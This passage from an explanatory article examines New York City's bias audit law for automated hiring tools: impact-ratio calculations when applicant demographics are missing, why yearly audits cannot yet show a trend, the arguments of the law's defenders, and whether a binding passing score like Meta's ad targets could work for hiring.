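| 100 women and 100 men, none advanced | 450 of 1,100 = 40.9% | 500 of 1,100 = 45.5% | 0.90 |
| All women, none advanced | 450 of 1,200 = 37.5% | 500 of 1,000 = 50.0% | 0.75 |
| All women, all advanced | 650 of 1,200 = 54.2% | 500 of 1,000 = 50.0% | 1.00 |

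In the third row, a tool that had passed the four-fifths test fails it. If men's selection rate stayed at 50%, the tool would fail even if only 126 of the 200 were rejected women.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for the real audits:

lowest selection rate = people advanced ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest selection rate = (people advanced + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

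In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes that every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question and that the tool rejected all of them, which is very unlikely. When the researchers instead divided these applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Employers could narrow the range without asking anyone's race or sex, because they know how many of these applicants advanced, but the law doesn't require them to publish that number.

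### Have the tools become fairer?

Comparing a tool's yearly audits should show whether it is improving. Gerchick and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have tried this. They could match 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a 2024 report on the same tool and employer or vendor. The organisations behind the other 12 may have dropped the tool, stopped publishing, or put the new report where the researchers didn't find it.

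Even the 13 pairs could not show a trend. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's report, so they could not show a change. Others combined old and new data. Suppose a tool advances half of male applicants every year, and an update raises the share of women it advances from 35% to 45%. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.90, but an audit that pools equal numbers of applicants from each year will report 0.80, which understates the improvement by half. Reports also seldom gave a version number, so readers could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool.

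Employers and auditors often erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers could make their comparison only because they had saved copies. They recommend that the city keep every audit in one public archive, and that each audit include the tool's version and the dates of the data used.

The law's effect on hiring tools is therefore unmeasured. Better records would help but would not be enough, because hiring software might have improved without the law. Many vendors sell the same product across the country, which makes it hard to find comparable tools that the law did not affect. A researcher could compare tools that many New York employers use with tools sold mainly elsewhere, ideally using test scores from before July 2023, but no such scores appear to be public.

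### What defenders of the law can say

The law's defenders can reasonably reply that the 116 audits cover only the first 16 months, and that few organisations had published more than one report. Vendors may need longer than that to collect data, rebuild a model and move their customers to it. The audits are also public evidence that did not exist before. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a low ratio as a starting point, so the law may create legal pressure without setting a passing score.

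The law may also have worked before any audit was published. An employer that had to publish its results might have tested the tool privately, seen a bad ratio and cancelled the contract. A vendor might have fixed its product before the first official audit. A collection of published reports would not show either success.

But an employer that saw a bad ratio could instead keep the tool, tell its recruiters to treat the score as advice and decide that the law no longer applied. It too would publish nothing. The fear of lawsuits could therefore push employers either to use a better tool or to avoid having an audit. Confidential vendor records showing which customers left and which models changed between 2021, when the city passed the law, and 2023 could help distinguish between these responses.

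### Would a passing score work for hiring?

Meta's case suggests that a binding numerical target works, but New York could not simply apply one to every impact ratio. With a minimum of 0.8, more than half of the published audits would have failed, some probably because of chance results in very small groups. Meta's targets avoid this problem because they exclude ads with fewer than 300 impressions and allow a fixed share of the rest to miss the limit. A hiring rule could include similar allowances.

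The harder problem is how companies would reach the number. Meta's system raises or lowers bids to balance an ad's audience. An employer can't do the equivalent, because federal law forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. It could instead find a fairer way of judging applicants that still predicted who would do the job well. It could also meet the target by advancing fewer people from the most successful group, much as Meta narrowed its gaps while showing ads to fewer people.

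A more flexible rule would require employers to act on a poor result without setting the outcome they must reach. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 might have to find the cause, look for a less discriminatory alternative, and publish a second audit of the changed tool on comparable data. The city could then see whether the gap had narrowed, provided employers could no longer decide that the rule did not apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, which would at least give inspectors a list to check.
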